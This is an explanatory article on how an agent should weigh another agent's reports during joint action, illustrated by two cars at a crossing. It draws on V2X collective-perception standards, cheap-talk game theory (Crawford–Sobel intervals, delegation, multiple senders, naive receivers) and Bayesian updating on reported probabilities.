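# Trusting another agent's reported beliefs during real-time joint action

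## What is an agent deciding when it acts on another's report?

Agents that act together, whether people, vehicles or computer programs, often have to rely on a partner's report of something they cannot see. The partner may be mistaken, want a different outcome, or be under an attacker's control, and the agents usually have to act before anyone can find out which.

Suppose a car is nearing a crossing and a parked truck blocks its view. Another car, waiting on the far side of the truck, can see the crossing. Every tenth of a second, it broadcasts a short radio message reporting whether its sensors detect a pedestrian or a clear crossing. The approaching car must brake or proceed.

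Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, use nearly the same scene to illustrate collective perception, in which vehicles and roadside units broadcast what they perceive around them. Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CooperDrive*, tested this kind of sharing with two Toyota minivans at junctions where one could see traffic that the other could not. With shared detections, the shortest predicted time to a collision rose from 2.05 to 6.62 seconds, and the share of planning steps that broke a safety constraint fell from 18% to 2%. But both vans belonged to the same research team, so these figures measure the benefit of a report that nobody had reason to doubt.

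### Who knows what at the crossing

*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) describes a game theory model in which a sender learns a fact that the receiver does not know, called the sender's private information, and sends a message. The receiver then picks an action. What each of them gains or loses depends on the fact and the action but not on the message itself, which is why the message is called "cheap talk". Here the watching car is the sender, the approaching car is the receiver, and the private information is whether anyone is on the crossing.

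A report here is any message about the state of the world. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles that exchange raw sensor data, processed detections and high-level intentions. The sensor data and detections are reports, and so is a bare probability such as "70% likely a pedestrian".

The psychology review *Joint Action* repeats an earlier definition of joint action as social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change their environment. Its examples include carrying a sofa and playing a duet. Two cars that pass each other safely at a crossing just about qualify, though they share much less of a goal than two people carrying a sofa.

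The receiver is choosing an action, and it can do so without settling whether the sender is honest. The sender's honesty and competence matter to the extent that they change the probability that a pedestrian is present. A receiver that considers the sender unreliable may still do best to brake.

### Why a report may be false

The most obvious reason a report can be wrong is sensor error. A camera takes a shadow for a person, or misses a child in dark clothes. A receiver that knows how often these errors happen can allow for them. It helps if the sender passes on its detector's confidence, but only if that number reflects how likely the detection is to be correct. The European standard for these messages, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), provides an optional quality score from 0 to 15 for each object. With the default settings, the score is an average of three ratings: the detector's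 confidence, how consistently it has found the object, and how long it has known about the object, at one point per tenth of a second. A pedestrian detected with complete confidence therefore starts at 10 and takes a second and a half to reach 15. The score may be good enough for ranking objects, but it is misleading as a probability because a person who has only just stepped into the road gets the lowest score.

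A stale report was true when the sensor made the measurement, so the remedy is to know the report's age and estimate where the pedestrian is now. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore requires messages to carry measurement timestamps, and ETSI requires a measurement time for every object. Frequent messages can still contain old data. Under the ETSI rules, a sender may send messages every tenth of a second but repeat an already reported pedestrian only about every half second, during which a car at 50 km/h covers seven metres. Sending more data doesn't always help either. When Todisco and colleagues simulated a crowded motorway, reception fell fastest with distance when vehicles broadcast everything they saw every tenth of a second. Longer intervals extended the range but provided fewer updates.

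Suppose the watching car wants to turn across the other car's path. It gains if the approaching car brakes, so it has a motive to report a pedestrian whatever it sees. This is an interest gap, the difference between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver. If the receiver would do best to pass at 40 km/h and the sender wants it to slow to 20, the gap is 20 km/h. Better cameras will not close the gap, and neither will repeated reports, since the sender can repeat a false one ten times a second. It does help to know what the sender wants. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes listeners who start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A receiver that asks this about the turning car has reason to doubt "pedestrian" but can largely believe "clear", because reporting "clear" works against the sender's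 own interest. The other response is to change what the sender gains or loses by lying.

Penalties do little against a compromised sender. The receiver cannot infer the aims of an attacker who has taken over the watching car from the traffic situation, and the car's owner would have to pay any fine. A good record is also weak evidence, because the attacker can send accurate reports until the one occasion that matters. Digital signatures don't rule out false reports either. Under the ETSI rules, a certificate shows that its holder has permission to send this type of message, so an insider, meaning a participant with valid credentials that sends false data, passes the check. Evidence the attacker does not control can expose the lie, and ETSI notes that a receiver may be able to identify manipulated data if it has enough independent sources with their integrity intact.

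A late but accurate report mainly needs correcting for the time that has passed, whereas a report that an attacker made up can't be corrected. Designers are nonetheless tempted to combine delay, confidence and trust in the source into one number. The planner that Qu and colleagues tested uses all three to reduce the weight of a detection from another vehicle. That is reasonable for two cooperating minivans, but less so when an attacker may be sending reports.

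### Reports and statements of intention

"There is a pedestrian" and "I will yield" may arrive over the same radio within the same second, but the first is a report and the second is a statement of intention. *Speech Acts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up the same, but the man had to buy what was on his list, while the detective had to list what the man bought. A report is like the detective's list, so it is wrong if it doesn't match what is happening at the crossing. A statement of intention is like the shopping list, because the sender has to make it true by what it does next. Even a sincere statement of intention can turn out false if the sender changes its mind or its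 brakes fail.

A receiver therefore has more to ask about a stated intention than about a private fact. For a private fact, Farrell and Rabin have the listener ask whether the speaker would want to be believed if the statement were true, and whether she might also want to be believed if it were false. For a stated plan, the listener also needs to ask whether the speaker would have a reason to carry it out once she thinks he believes her. When a watching car says "I will yield" at a crossing, the statement does well on all three questions. If the approaching car believes it and drives on, the watching car has good reason to stay put, and a car that meant to go would be unlikely to want the other to think the way was open.

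Other announced plans are less credible. In a game that Farrell and Rabin discuss, two hunters each score 9 if both go after a stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who announces "stag", and thinks her partner believes it, has a reason to follow through. But she would also want her partner to go after the stag if she intended to hunt rabbits, because she would then score 8 instead of 7, so her announcement is weak evidence of what she will do. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such talk achieves nothing, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal in practice.

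Joint action needs both reports about the world and statements of intention. Two drivers who know that a pedestrian is there still need to know which of them will move first, and a driver can't conclude that the crossing is empty just because the other car will yield. People confuse the two kinds of message. When one driver waves another through, the first is stating an intention, but the second may easily take it as a report that the road is clear. According to Todisco and colleagues, European planners separate the two, with a stage of "I share what I see" followed by a later one in which vehicles also share what they plan to do and negotiate their paths.

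### From a report to a probability

To use a report of fact, the receiver needs three numbers. The first is the prior, the probability it assigns to a pedestrian being present before any message arrives, say 5%. The other two are how often the sender reports "present" when there is a pedestrian and when there is none. Suppose these are 95% and 2% for an honest detector.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

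posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For "present" it is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by this ratio gives posterior odds (the odds after the message) of 47.5 to 19, or 2.5 to 1. The probability of a pedestrian is then 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%.

In 2,000 approaches to the crossing, there are 100 with a pedestrian, and the detector reports 95 of them. It also raises 38 false alarms in the 1,900 approaches without one. So 95 of the 133 "present" reports are true, which is again 71%. This is lower than the figure near 95% that many people expect, because empty crossings are so common that even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

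The same count gives the probability of a pedestrian after a "clear" report. The detector reports "clear" 5 times with a pedestrian there and 1,862 times without, so the probability is about 0.27%. The likelihood ratio for a pedestrian is now 0.05 / 0.98, or roughly 0.05, and a ratio below 1 lowers the probability. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. If the turning car reports a pedestrian whether or not there is one, its message is equally probable in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the receiver's probability stays at 5%.

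### When to brake

A probability does not settle what to do until the receiver knows what each mistake would cost. Let a needless brake cost 1 and a missed pedestrian cost 100, and let the right action cost nothing. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and proceeding has an expected cost of p × 100. Braking is cheaper whenever

100p > 1 − p, that is, p > 1/101

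or just under 1%. With other costs the threshold is the cost of a needless brake divided by the sum of the two costs.

The prior of 5% is already above the threshold, so the approaching car should brake before it hears any report. "Present" confirms that decision, so only "clear" changes what the car does. If the detector is honest, braking on "present" and driving on after "clear" lowers the expected loss per approach to about 0.27, compared with 0.95 for always braking and 5 for always driving on. All of that gain comes from the occasions when the car believes "clear" and keeps going, which are also the occasions when a false report can kill someone. With false alarms held at 2%, acting on "clear" remains the better choice as long as the sender misses fewer than about 19% of pedestrians, whatever the reason for the misses.

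At a quieter crossing, "present" is the report that changes the decision. With a prior of 0.5% the car should drive on by default, and "present" lifts the probability to about 19%, far above the threshold. The planner that Qu and colleagues built behaves as if it were always in this situation. Detections from the other vehicle can add obstacles to its model of the road, and the speed limit it computes with them is never higher than the one it would compute alone. The car therefore never speeds up because of a false "clear", but it also gets no benefit from a true one.

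"Clear" is also harder to transmit than it looks. A message that lists no pedestrian may come from a car that could not see the crossing. Under the ETSI rules, a sender also leaves out objects with a quality score of 3 or less, and on a busy channel it may drop those it rates least valuable. Before inferring that an area is clear because no objects are listed there, the receiver needs to know which areas the sender's sensors covered, and the standard has fields for that. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) describes an earlier message format with an optional field for areas that contained no objects.

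### What the deadline changes

Besides braking and proceeding, the car can wait a tenth of a second for the next message. Waiting postpones the decision only if the car will still be able to stop afterwards. At 50 km/h it travels 1.4 metres in that time, and if it can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop. Thirty metres from the crossing, it can receive about eleven more messages and still stop in time. Fifteen metres away, it can't wait for even one, because it would be too close to stop when the message arrived. Waiting at that point is the same as proceeding, which without a report has an expected loss of 5, compared with 0.95 for braking.

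Qu and colleagues measured an average of 89 milliseconds from sensing to planning, so at this speed the car travels more than a metre before it can choose what to do. It can gain time by slowing down early. At 30 km/h it can stop within about five metres, so it can keep receiving reports until it is almost at the crossing, and slowing is acceptable whether the report turns out true or false. The drawback is a short delay at every crossing that was empty all along.

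## How much can a report convey when the sender wants a different outcome?

The 95% and 2% in the calculation at the crossing described a detector, which makes the same errors whoever is listening. A sender that chooses its messages has no fixed error rates. How often it falsely reports a pedestrian depends on whether the receiver will believe it, and whether the receiver should believe it depends on how often the sender does this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when both sides reason this way. It shows that when the gap between their interests is small, the sender can convey some information, but only in coarse terms, and that the size of the gap determines how coarse.

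### The Crawford–Sobel model

To apply the model, let the approaching car choose how much to slow down instead of only whether to brake. It is travelling at 50 km/h. Depending on where the pedestrian is, the best reduction in speed lies anywhere from zero, for an empty crossing, to 50 km/h, for a full stop. Rescale this range to run from 0 to 1 and call the best reduction θ. The watching car knows θ. The approaching car knows only that θ is uniformly distributed, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It hears a message and chooses a reduction, a. The losses are

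receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The receiver does best when a = θ and the sender when a = θ + b, so b is the gap between their interests, and both cars know b. Each car's loss is the square of its error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The message itself doesn't affect either car's loss, which makes this cheap talk. If b = 0.1, the sender, which is the watching car, wants the other car to slow by 5 km/h more than it needs to.

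If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would report θ + b. The receiver could subtract b, but a sender that expected this would add another b, and so on without end. Reports can still be informative because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message need not have a precise meaning. If the receiver responds to messages with only a few different actions, even the smallest available exaggeration may overshoot the sender's preferred outcome by so much that the sender would rather tell the truth.

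Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the range of possible θ values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains θ. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

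Wolitzky (2024) proves in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, that the number of intervals is limited. For any two reductions that the receiver sometimes chooses in the crossing, there is a value of θ at which the sender is indifferent between them. The sender prefers the low reduction when θ is below that value and the high one when θ is above it. The receiver can therefore infer which side θ is on, and it sets the low reduction no higher than that value and the high one no lower. At the point of indifference, the sender's preferred reduction is b above θ and exactly halfway between the two. The high reduction must therefore be at least 2b above the low one, which limits how many reductions fit between 0 and 1.

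### Why each interval is 4b longer than the last

Let x, y and z be three successive boundaries, so that one interval runs from x to y and the next from y to z. On hearing which interval θ is in, the receiver acts at its midpoint, because the average of the possible values minimises the expected squared error. A sender that observes exactly y has to be indifferent between the two midpoints. If it preferred the higher one, a sender that observed a value slightly below y would prefer it too and would send the higher message, so y could not be the boundary. The same reasoning rules out a preference for the lower one. Since this sender wants y + b, indifference requires

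y + b = ½ [ (x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The sender is always tempted to claim the next interval up, but is deterred because the receiver would then slow far too much. This deterrent works only if the next interval is long enough to put its midpoint far away.

If the first interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), which equals NL + 2bN(N − 1). The total must be 1 and L must be greater than zero, so N intervals fit only if

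2bN(N − 1) < 1

The largest number of intervals N that satisfies this condition is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. Two or more intervals are possible only if b < 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, the only interval is the whole range from 0 to 1, so the report conveys nothing about θ.

### The crossing with a gap of 5 km/h

For b = 0.1 the formula gives 1.79, which rounds up to two intervals. Their lengths must add up to 1 and differ by 0.4, so they are 0.3 and 0.7. The watching car can convey "slow a little", meaning the best reduction is below 15 km/h, or "slow a lot", meaning it is above. The receiver then acts at 0.15 or 0.65, slowing by 7.5 or 32.5 km/h. When the best reduction is exactly 15 km/h, the watching car wants a reduction of 20 km/h, which is 12.5 km/h away from both of the receiver's possible reductions.

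An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to the receiver's expected loss, because θ falls in it with probability L and the average squared error inside it is L²/12. The total is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. Without a report, the receiver would act at 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The square roots of these losses correspond to typical errors of about 9 km/h with the report and 14 km/h without it.

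The short interval is at the bottom of the range, so this sender is more precise when reporting that less slowing is needed. This fits the earlier point that "clear" is easier to believe from a car that wants others to brake. The 20 km/h gap used to introduce the term is 0.4 on this scale, which is large enough that the sender conveys nothing in this model.

The sender's incentive to exaggerate also hurts the sender. Its expected loss is the receiver's loss plus b², here about 0.041. If it could commit to reporting θ exactly, it would lose only 0.01. Both cars would therefore benefit from a way to prevent or penalize lying, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the case in which the sender incurs a loss from lying itself.

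### Babbling

A gap below 1/4 makes an informative report possible but does not guarantee one. Every cheap talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to what it knows and the receiver ignores them. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the messages contain no information for the receiver to use and the sender cannot influence a receiver that ignores them.

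Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and one has no motive to mislead the other. In their example, a worker knows whether her ability is high or low, and both she and the employer want her in the job that suits her. The employer could treat "my ability is high" as meaningless, but both would then be worse off.

A more formal test, which Wolitzky attributes to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, is whether a sender that has observed the lowest possible θ would gain by proving it. In the example with b = 0.1, a car that sees an empty crossing wants the other to slow by 5 km/h. Under babbling the other car slows by 25 km/h, but with proof that the crossing was empty it would not slow at all. The sender would much prefer that, so babbling fails the test. In the equilibrium with two intervals, the receiver slows by 7.5 km/h, which is closer to 5 than zero is,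 so the sender would not gain by proving what it saw. For two vehicles, whether babbling occurs depends mostly on standards. If engineers have fixed in advance what each message means, the sender's motives are the receiver's only reason to treat messages as noise.

Those motives can still be enough to make a report uninformative, as when the turning car reports a pedestrian whatever it sees. But such a car may be able to convey something else. Wolitzky works through an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, wants only to make a sale, and knows what each is worth to a buyer who will take at most one. Praising both would tell the buyer nothing, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, the turning car could credibly say which side of the road a pedestrian would be on, provided it doesn't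 care which way the other car steers. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because a sender with no stake in which message it sends could be swayed by any slight preference the receiver doesn't know about.

### Letting the sender decide

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that someone who depends on a biased but better informed agent does better to hand over the decision than to listen to the agent, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty. At the crossing, handing over means the watching car sets the other car's speed. The watching car always chooses θ + b, so the receiver loses b². For b = 0.1 that is 0.01, about a third of the 0.031 it loses by listening to the report and discounting it.

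| Gap in km/h | b | Most intervals | Receiver's loss with the best report | Receiver's loss if the sender decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 12.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The receiver does better by letting the sender decide until the bias b reaches about 0.29, where the loss from doing so, b², equals the loss of 1/12 from acting with no report. Between 0.25 and 0.29, the receiver should let the sender decide even though it could learn nothing from the sender's report. This is because a receiver that keeps control removes the bias on average but loses information, and over most of the range the information is worth more than removing the bias.

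The receiver can improve on this by limiting the sender's choice. In Wolitzky's notes, the best rule for the receiver in this setting lets the sender choose any action up to 1 − b, which lowers the loss for b = 0.1 to about 0.0087. At the crossing, however, this rule would prevent the watching car from slowing the other by more than 45 km/h, so the other car could never stop completely, even for a pedestrian directly in front of it. The rule is best only because the model assigns equal loss to braking too much and braking too little. No designer would accept it under the earlier penalties of 1 for a needless brake and 100 for a missed pedestrian.

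The result also depends on the receiver giving up control permanently. Suppose the watching car picks θ + b and the receiver can still change the speed. The receiver can subtract b to find θ and will want to act on that instead. A sender that foresees this will choose a different number, which returns them to cheap talk. Dessein found that keeping even a veto usually leaves the receiver worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A car that follows another's instructions except when its own safety system overrides them has kept a veto. That may be the right design, but the figure of b² no longer applies.

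A receiver also can't safely hand the decision to the sender if it doesn't know the gap between their preferred outcomes. The loss is b² only if that gap is b, and an attacker controlling the watching car could choose the worst speed every time. Handing over is unattractive, too, when the sender knows only part of what matters. The watching car sees the crossing but perhaps not the motorcyclist close behind the approaching car. Handing over the decision may also change what the sender chooses to find out. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the power to decide learns which decision is best for itself. A car that controlled another's speed might likewise point its sensors at whatever mattered for its own turn.

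When the receiver can only brake or proceed, a message can at most recommend one of the two. A receiver that always follows the recommendation effectively lets the sender decide. If the turning car always recommends braking, the receiver's expected loss at the busier crossing is 0.95, the same as if it always braked without any message.

### Promises that tell the listener nothing

So far the sender has reported a fact it cannot change. Aumann argued in 1990, using the stag hunt described earlier, that a promise can carry no information even if it would be worth keeping once the receiver believed it. In his game, the players score 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts rabbits, that player scores 8 and the other scores 0.

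Let q be the probability that a hunter's partner will go after the stag. Hunting stag is worth 9q on average and hunting rabbits is worth 8q + 7(1 − q), or 7 + q. Stag is better only if

9q > 7 + q, that is, q > 7/8

For a listener who initially thinks stag and rabbits are equally likely, the announcement "I will hunt stag" would therefore need a likelihood ratio of more than 7. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits has a motive to say this too. If both kinds of hunter always say it, the ratio is 1 and the listener should ignore the announcement.

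One can defend Farrell and Rabin's view that such talk would help anyway by supposing that the speaker has not yet chosen her move. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, quotes an earlier remark by Farrell that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses a move before a message, but that matters are unclear if the message comes first. A speaker who has not yet decided has no plan to hunt rabbit that she must hide, and if she thinks her partner believes her, she has a reason to choose stag. Experiments have given both sides some support. Charness found that players coordinated well when the message came first, while Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, found such agreements fragile.

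Automated vehicles are probably closer to the case that favours Aumann, because a planner usually chooses a path before broadcasting it. But a message loses credibility only when a vehicle benefits from its partner taking a risk whatever the vehicle itself plans to do. "I will yield" therefore remains credible at the crossing, since a vehicle that planned to go would risk a collision if its partner went too.

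Some promises get broken even if everyone believes them. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Farrell and Rabin use, two partners each score 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner scores 5 and the other scores 8. Saying "I will work hard" gives the speaker no reason to do so, since slacking earns a higher score whatever the partner does.

### What a second sender changes

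In theory, a receiver can learn everything by asking two senders instead of one. Suppose both see θ exactly and the receiver announces that if their reports differ, it will do something they both dislike. Neither can then gain by lying while the other tells the truth. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and does not consider it very robust. Two honest cars with slightly different sensors would disagree all the time, and each disagreement would trigger the punishment. The receiver also needs an action that both senders dislike. A sudden stop, for example, would not punish a car that wants the road to itself.

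The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied two experts who see the same state and speak one after the other. In their model, consulting the second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean opposite ways. At the crossing, a second car that also wants to turn would be a poor witness. A car waiting behind the approaching car would be a better one, because it wants the approaching car to keep moving.

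*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that when a decision has more than one dimension, two senders can usually reveal everything, however much their interests differ from the receiver's. Suppose an approaching car must choose how much to slow and how far to move sideways. The turning car wants it to slow too much but agrees with it about the sideways movement. A parked truck, which also has sensors, wants it to keep too far away but agrees with it about the speed. The approaching car should ask the turning car how far to move over and the truck how much to slow, because each shares its preference on that question. The method fails if both senders are biased in the same direction, because the receiver then has no unbiased sender to ask about that direction.

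The result is weaker when physical limits rule out some combinations of answers, a case Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) examined. Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip, so a car can't brake and swerve as hard as possible at once. A turning car that wants the other car to brake harder then has a motive to understate how far that car should move over, because less steering leaves more grip for braking. As Wolitzky presents their theorem, when the possible states form a smooth bounded region and the senders are biased in different directions, no equilibrium that is robust to small errors fully reveals the state. He adds that theorists have mostly studied whether full revelation is possible and have done little work on how much two senders convey when it isn't.

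Sensor noise is less damaging than the punishment scheme suggests, at least when the range of possible states is large. *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) constructs equilibria that come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the noise disappears. One round of messages is enough if each sender usually sees the exact truth and occasionally sees something unrelated. The construction needs two rounds if each sender sees a value near the truth, as is typical with a camera or radar.

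All these results assume that the senders act separately. Suppose the turning car and the truck each have a gap of size b in their own direction. If both answer honestly, each loses b² and the receiver loses nothing. If they instead agree to shade their answers by b/2 in each other's favour, each sender's loss falls to b²/2 and the receiver's rises to b²/2. Two independent owners would be tempted to break this agreement, since each does best to answer its own question truthfully whatever the other does. A single company that programmed both vehicles, or an attacker who had taken over both, could make both vehicles keep to it. The receiver therefore needs some reason to think that the senders have not coordinated, however many reports it gets.

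More often, each sender sees something the other can't. *Cheap Talk with Two Senders and Complementary Information* (McGee and Yang, 2011) models a case where one sender knows one quantity, the other knows a second, and the best action is their product. For example, one car might know how close a pedestrian is and another how slippery the road is, and the slipperiness matters more when the pedestrian is close. The receiver can't learn everything, because neither sender can check the other's report. But if the gap between what each sender wants and what the receiver wants is constant, then the more one sender reveals, the less the other gains by distorting, so making one more honest improves both reports. If the receiver hands over the decision, McGee and Yang find that it should choose the sender with the smaller gap, which then consults the other. This works best when both senders' gaps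 are in the same direction, since they then have less reason to mislead each other than to mislead the receiver.

### Why senders inflate their messages

In the Crawford–Sobel model nobody is fooled, because the receiver knows how the sender talks and corrects for it, and the words themselves don't matter. In practice, senders exaggerate and some listeners believe them. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, explain this by assuming that a share α of receivers is naive and follows the message literally, while the rest correct for the sender's behavior. The sender can't tell which kind it is addressing.

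Suppose the sender habitually adds an amount k to the truth, so that it sends m = θ + k. A sophisticated receiver subtracts k and a naive one doesn't. The sender's expected loss from a message m is

(1 − α)(m − k − θ − b)² + α(m − θ − b)²

For the habit to be stable, a small change in m must not reduce this loss when m = θ + k. Setting the derivative to zero at that point gives −(1 − α)b + α(k − b) = 0, and therefore

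k = b/α

If the gap is 5 km/h and every receiver is naive, the sender adds 5 km/h and gets exactly what it wants. If half are naive, it adds 10, and if a quarter are naive, it adds 20. The sender exaggerates more when fewer receivers are naive. It always gains by getting the sophisticated receivers to slow a little more, and it stops only because the naive ones are already slowing more than it wants. When few are naive, their excess slowing must be larger to outweigh that gain.

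Even a small share of naive receivers makes precise communication possible, whereas the Crawford–Sobel model allowed only intervals. Sophisticated receivers benefit because they subtract k and recover θ exactly, but naive receivers slow down 20 km/h too much in the last case.

Exact reports are impossible near the top of the range because the sender has no larger numbers left to use. On the scale from 0 to 1, with b = 0.1 and a quarter of receivers naive, the sender would have to add 0.4 to θ, so exact reports can't extend beyond θ = 0.6. Above some point the sender uses a few broad messages instead. The messages are therefore least detailed when the pedestrian is in most danger.

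Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that warning naive receivers can leave the others worse informed, because the range of exact reports narrows when fewer receivers are naive. Reducing the gap between the sender's and receivers' interests does not have this side effect. Cars on a road would be a mixed audience of this kind if older ones took every report at face value and newer ones corrected for bias, as long as the senders could choose what to transmit.

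### How well the assumptions fit real-time joint action

Crawford and Sobel assume that the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from its own. A driver can often guess the direction of the difference from the traffic, since a car with its indicator on probably wants others to slow down. The size is harder to guess, but a receiver with partial knowledge can still learn from some reports. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does. Low reports still reveal the truth exactly in this model, because a sender that wants a high action has no reason to send them when the truth is higher.

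Mistaking the direction of the sender's bias is far more dangerous. Suppose the approaching car expects the watching car to want it to slow by 5 km/h more than it would choose itself, but an attacker who wants a collision controls the watching car. When a full stop is necessary, the attacker sends "slow a little". The receiver slows by 7.5 km/h and enters the crossing at 42.5 km/h. It trusted the message because a turning car would have had no reason to understate the slowing needed, but the attacker does. If one side gains exactly what the other loses, every equilibrium leaves both no better off than babbling, where messages carry no information.

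A sender that broadcasts to several receivers may have a different gap with each. If two cars respond to the same message in the same way, the sender behaves as if it had the average of the two gaps, because losses are squared. A turning car that wants one driver to slow by 5 km/h too much and another by 5 km/h too little has an average gap of zero and can report honestly to both. But if a sender agrees completely with one receiver and has a gap of 0.8 with the other, the average is 0.4 and neither receiver learns anything. With private messages, at least the receiver that agrees with the sender could learn from its report.

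The model also allows only one message before the receiver acts, whereas the watching car can send ten a second. More rounds can help, but repeating the same message does not. In a scheme by Krishna and Morgan, which Wolitzky works through for b = 0.1, the sender first says whether θ is above or below 0.2. If it is above, a lottery that neither side controls gives the sender a 5/9 chance to also say whether θ is above 0.4. The two cars can run the lottery by each naming a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, adding the numbers and keeping the last two digits. A sender with a low θ prefers to say so at once, because otherwise it risks losing the lottery and having the receiver slow far too much.

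The scheme lowers the receiver's expected loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. For a gap this small, even a trusted go-between that passes on messages could not do better. With one step every tenth of a second, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about four metres during the three steps, which is a lot of road to use up for an improvement of less than 3%. *Noisy talk*, by Blume, Board and Kawamura, shows that a little random error in transmission can also improve communication for almost every size of gap. The receiver must be unable to tell a garbled message from an intended one, so radio messages that fail to arrive don't provide this benefit. Extra messages at a single crossing also differ from repeated meetings, in which a sender has a reputation to lose.

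The last assumption is that the receiver reasons perfectly. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that even deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. The difficulty seems to come from combining many possible states with many actions. When there are only two actions, such as braking and proceeding, the paper gives a fast method for computing the equilibrium that is best for the sender. Engineers could also do the calculation long before the car reaches the road.

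Receivers would still have to know how senders behave. In the case with naive receivers, the right correction depends on what share of receivers the sender believes are naive. If the sender believes a quarter are naive and the approaching car assumes the sender believes half are, the car subtracts 10 km/h from a report inflated by 20 and slows by 10 km/h more than necessary. If the sender believes half are naive and the car assumes a quarter, it subtracts 20 km/h from a report inflated by 10. It then slows by 10 km/h too little, which is a much worse mistake when someone is on the crossing.

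## How much weight should a reported probability get?

When the watching car transmits "90% likely a pedestrian", the number combines what its sensors detected with what it assumed beforehand. The approaching car has its own prior of 5%, so it needs to extract only the sender's evidence from that number. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he called the first fully Bayesian theory of this problem. A decision maker treats the expert's opinion as data, estimates how probable that opinion would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and updates by Bayes' rule.

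### Removing the sender's prior

Suppose the watching car started at 50%, perhaps because its designers tuned it on busy shopping streets. Its report of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and its prior odds were 1 to 1. The evidence is whatever moved it from one to the other:

likelihood ratio = reported odds / sender's prior odds = 9 / 1 = 9

The receiver multiplies its own prior odds of 1 to 19 (5%) by 9 and gets 9 to 19, or about 32%. Averaging its prior with the reported 90% would give 47.5%, and copying the report would give 90%.

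The car should brake at any of these figures, since its threshold is just under 1%. But a report of 10% from the same sender has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, which lowers the receiver's probability from 5% to about 0.6%, low enough to drive on. A receiver that averaged the two probabilities would go up to 7.5% and brake, treating evidence against a pedestrian as evidence for one because 10% is higher than 5%.

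Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, prove that dividing out the prior in this way gives the same result as seeing the sender's evidence directly, if two conditions hold. The sender and receiver must agree on how probable the sender's evidence is with and without a pedestrian, and their evidence must be independent given whether a pedestrian is there. If one shadow fooled both cameras, for example, the second condition would fail and multiplying would count the shadow twice.

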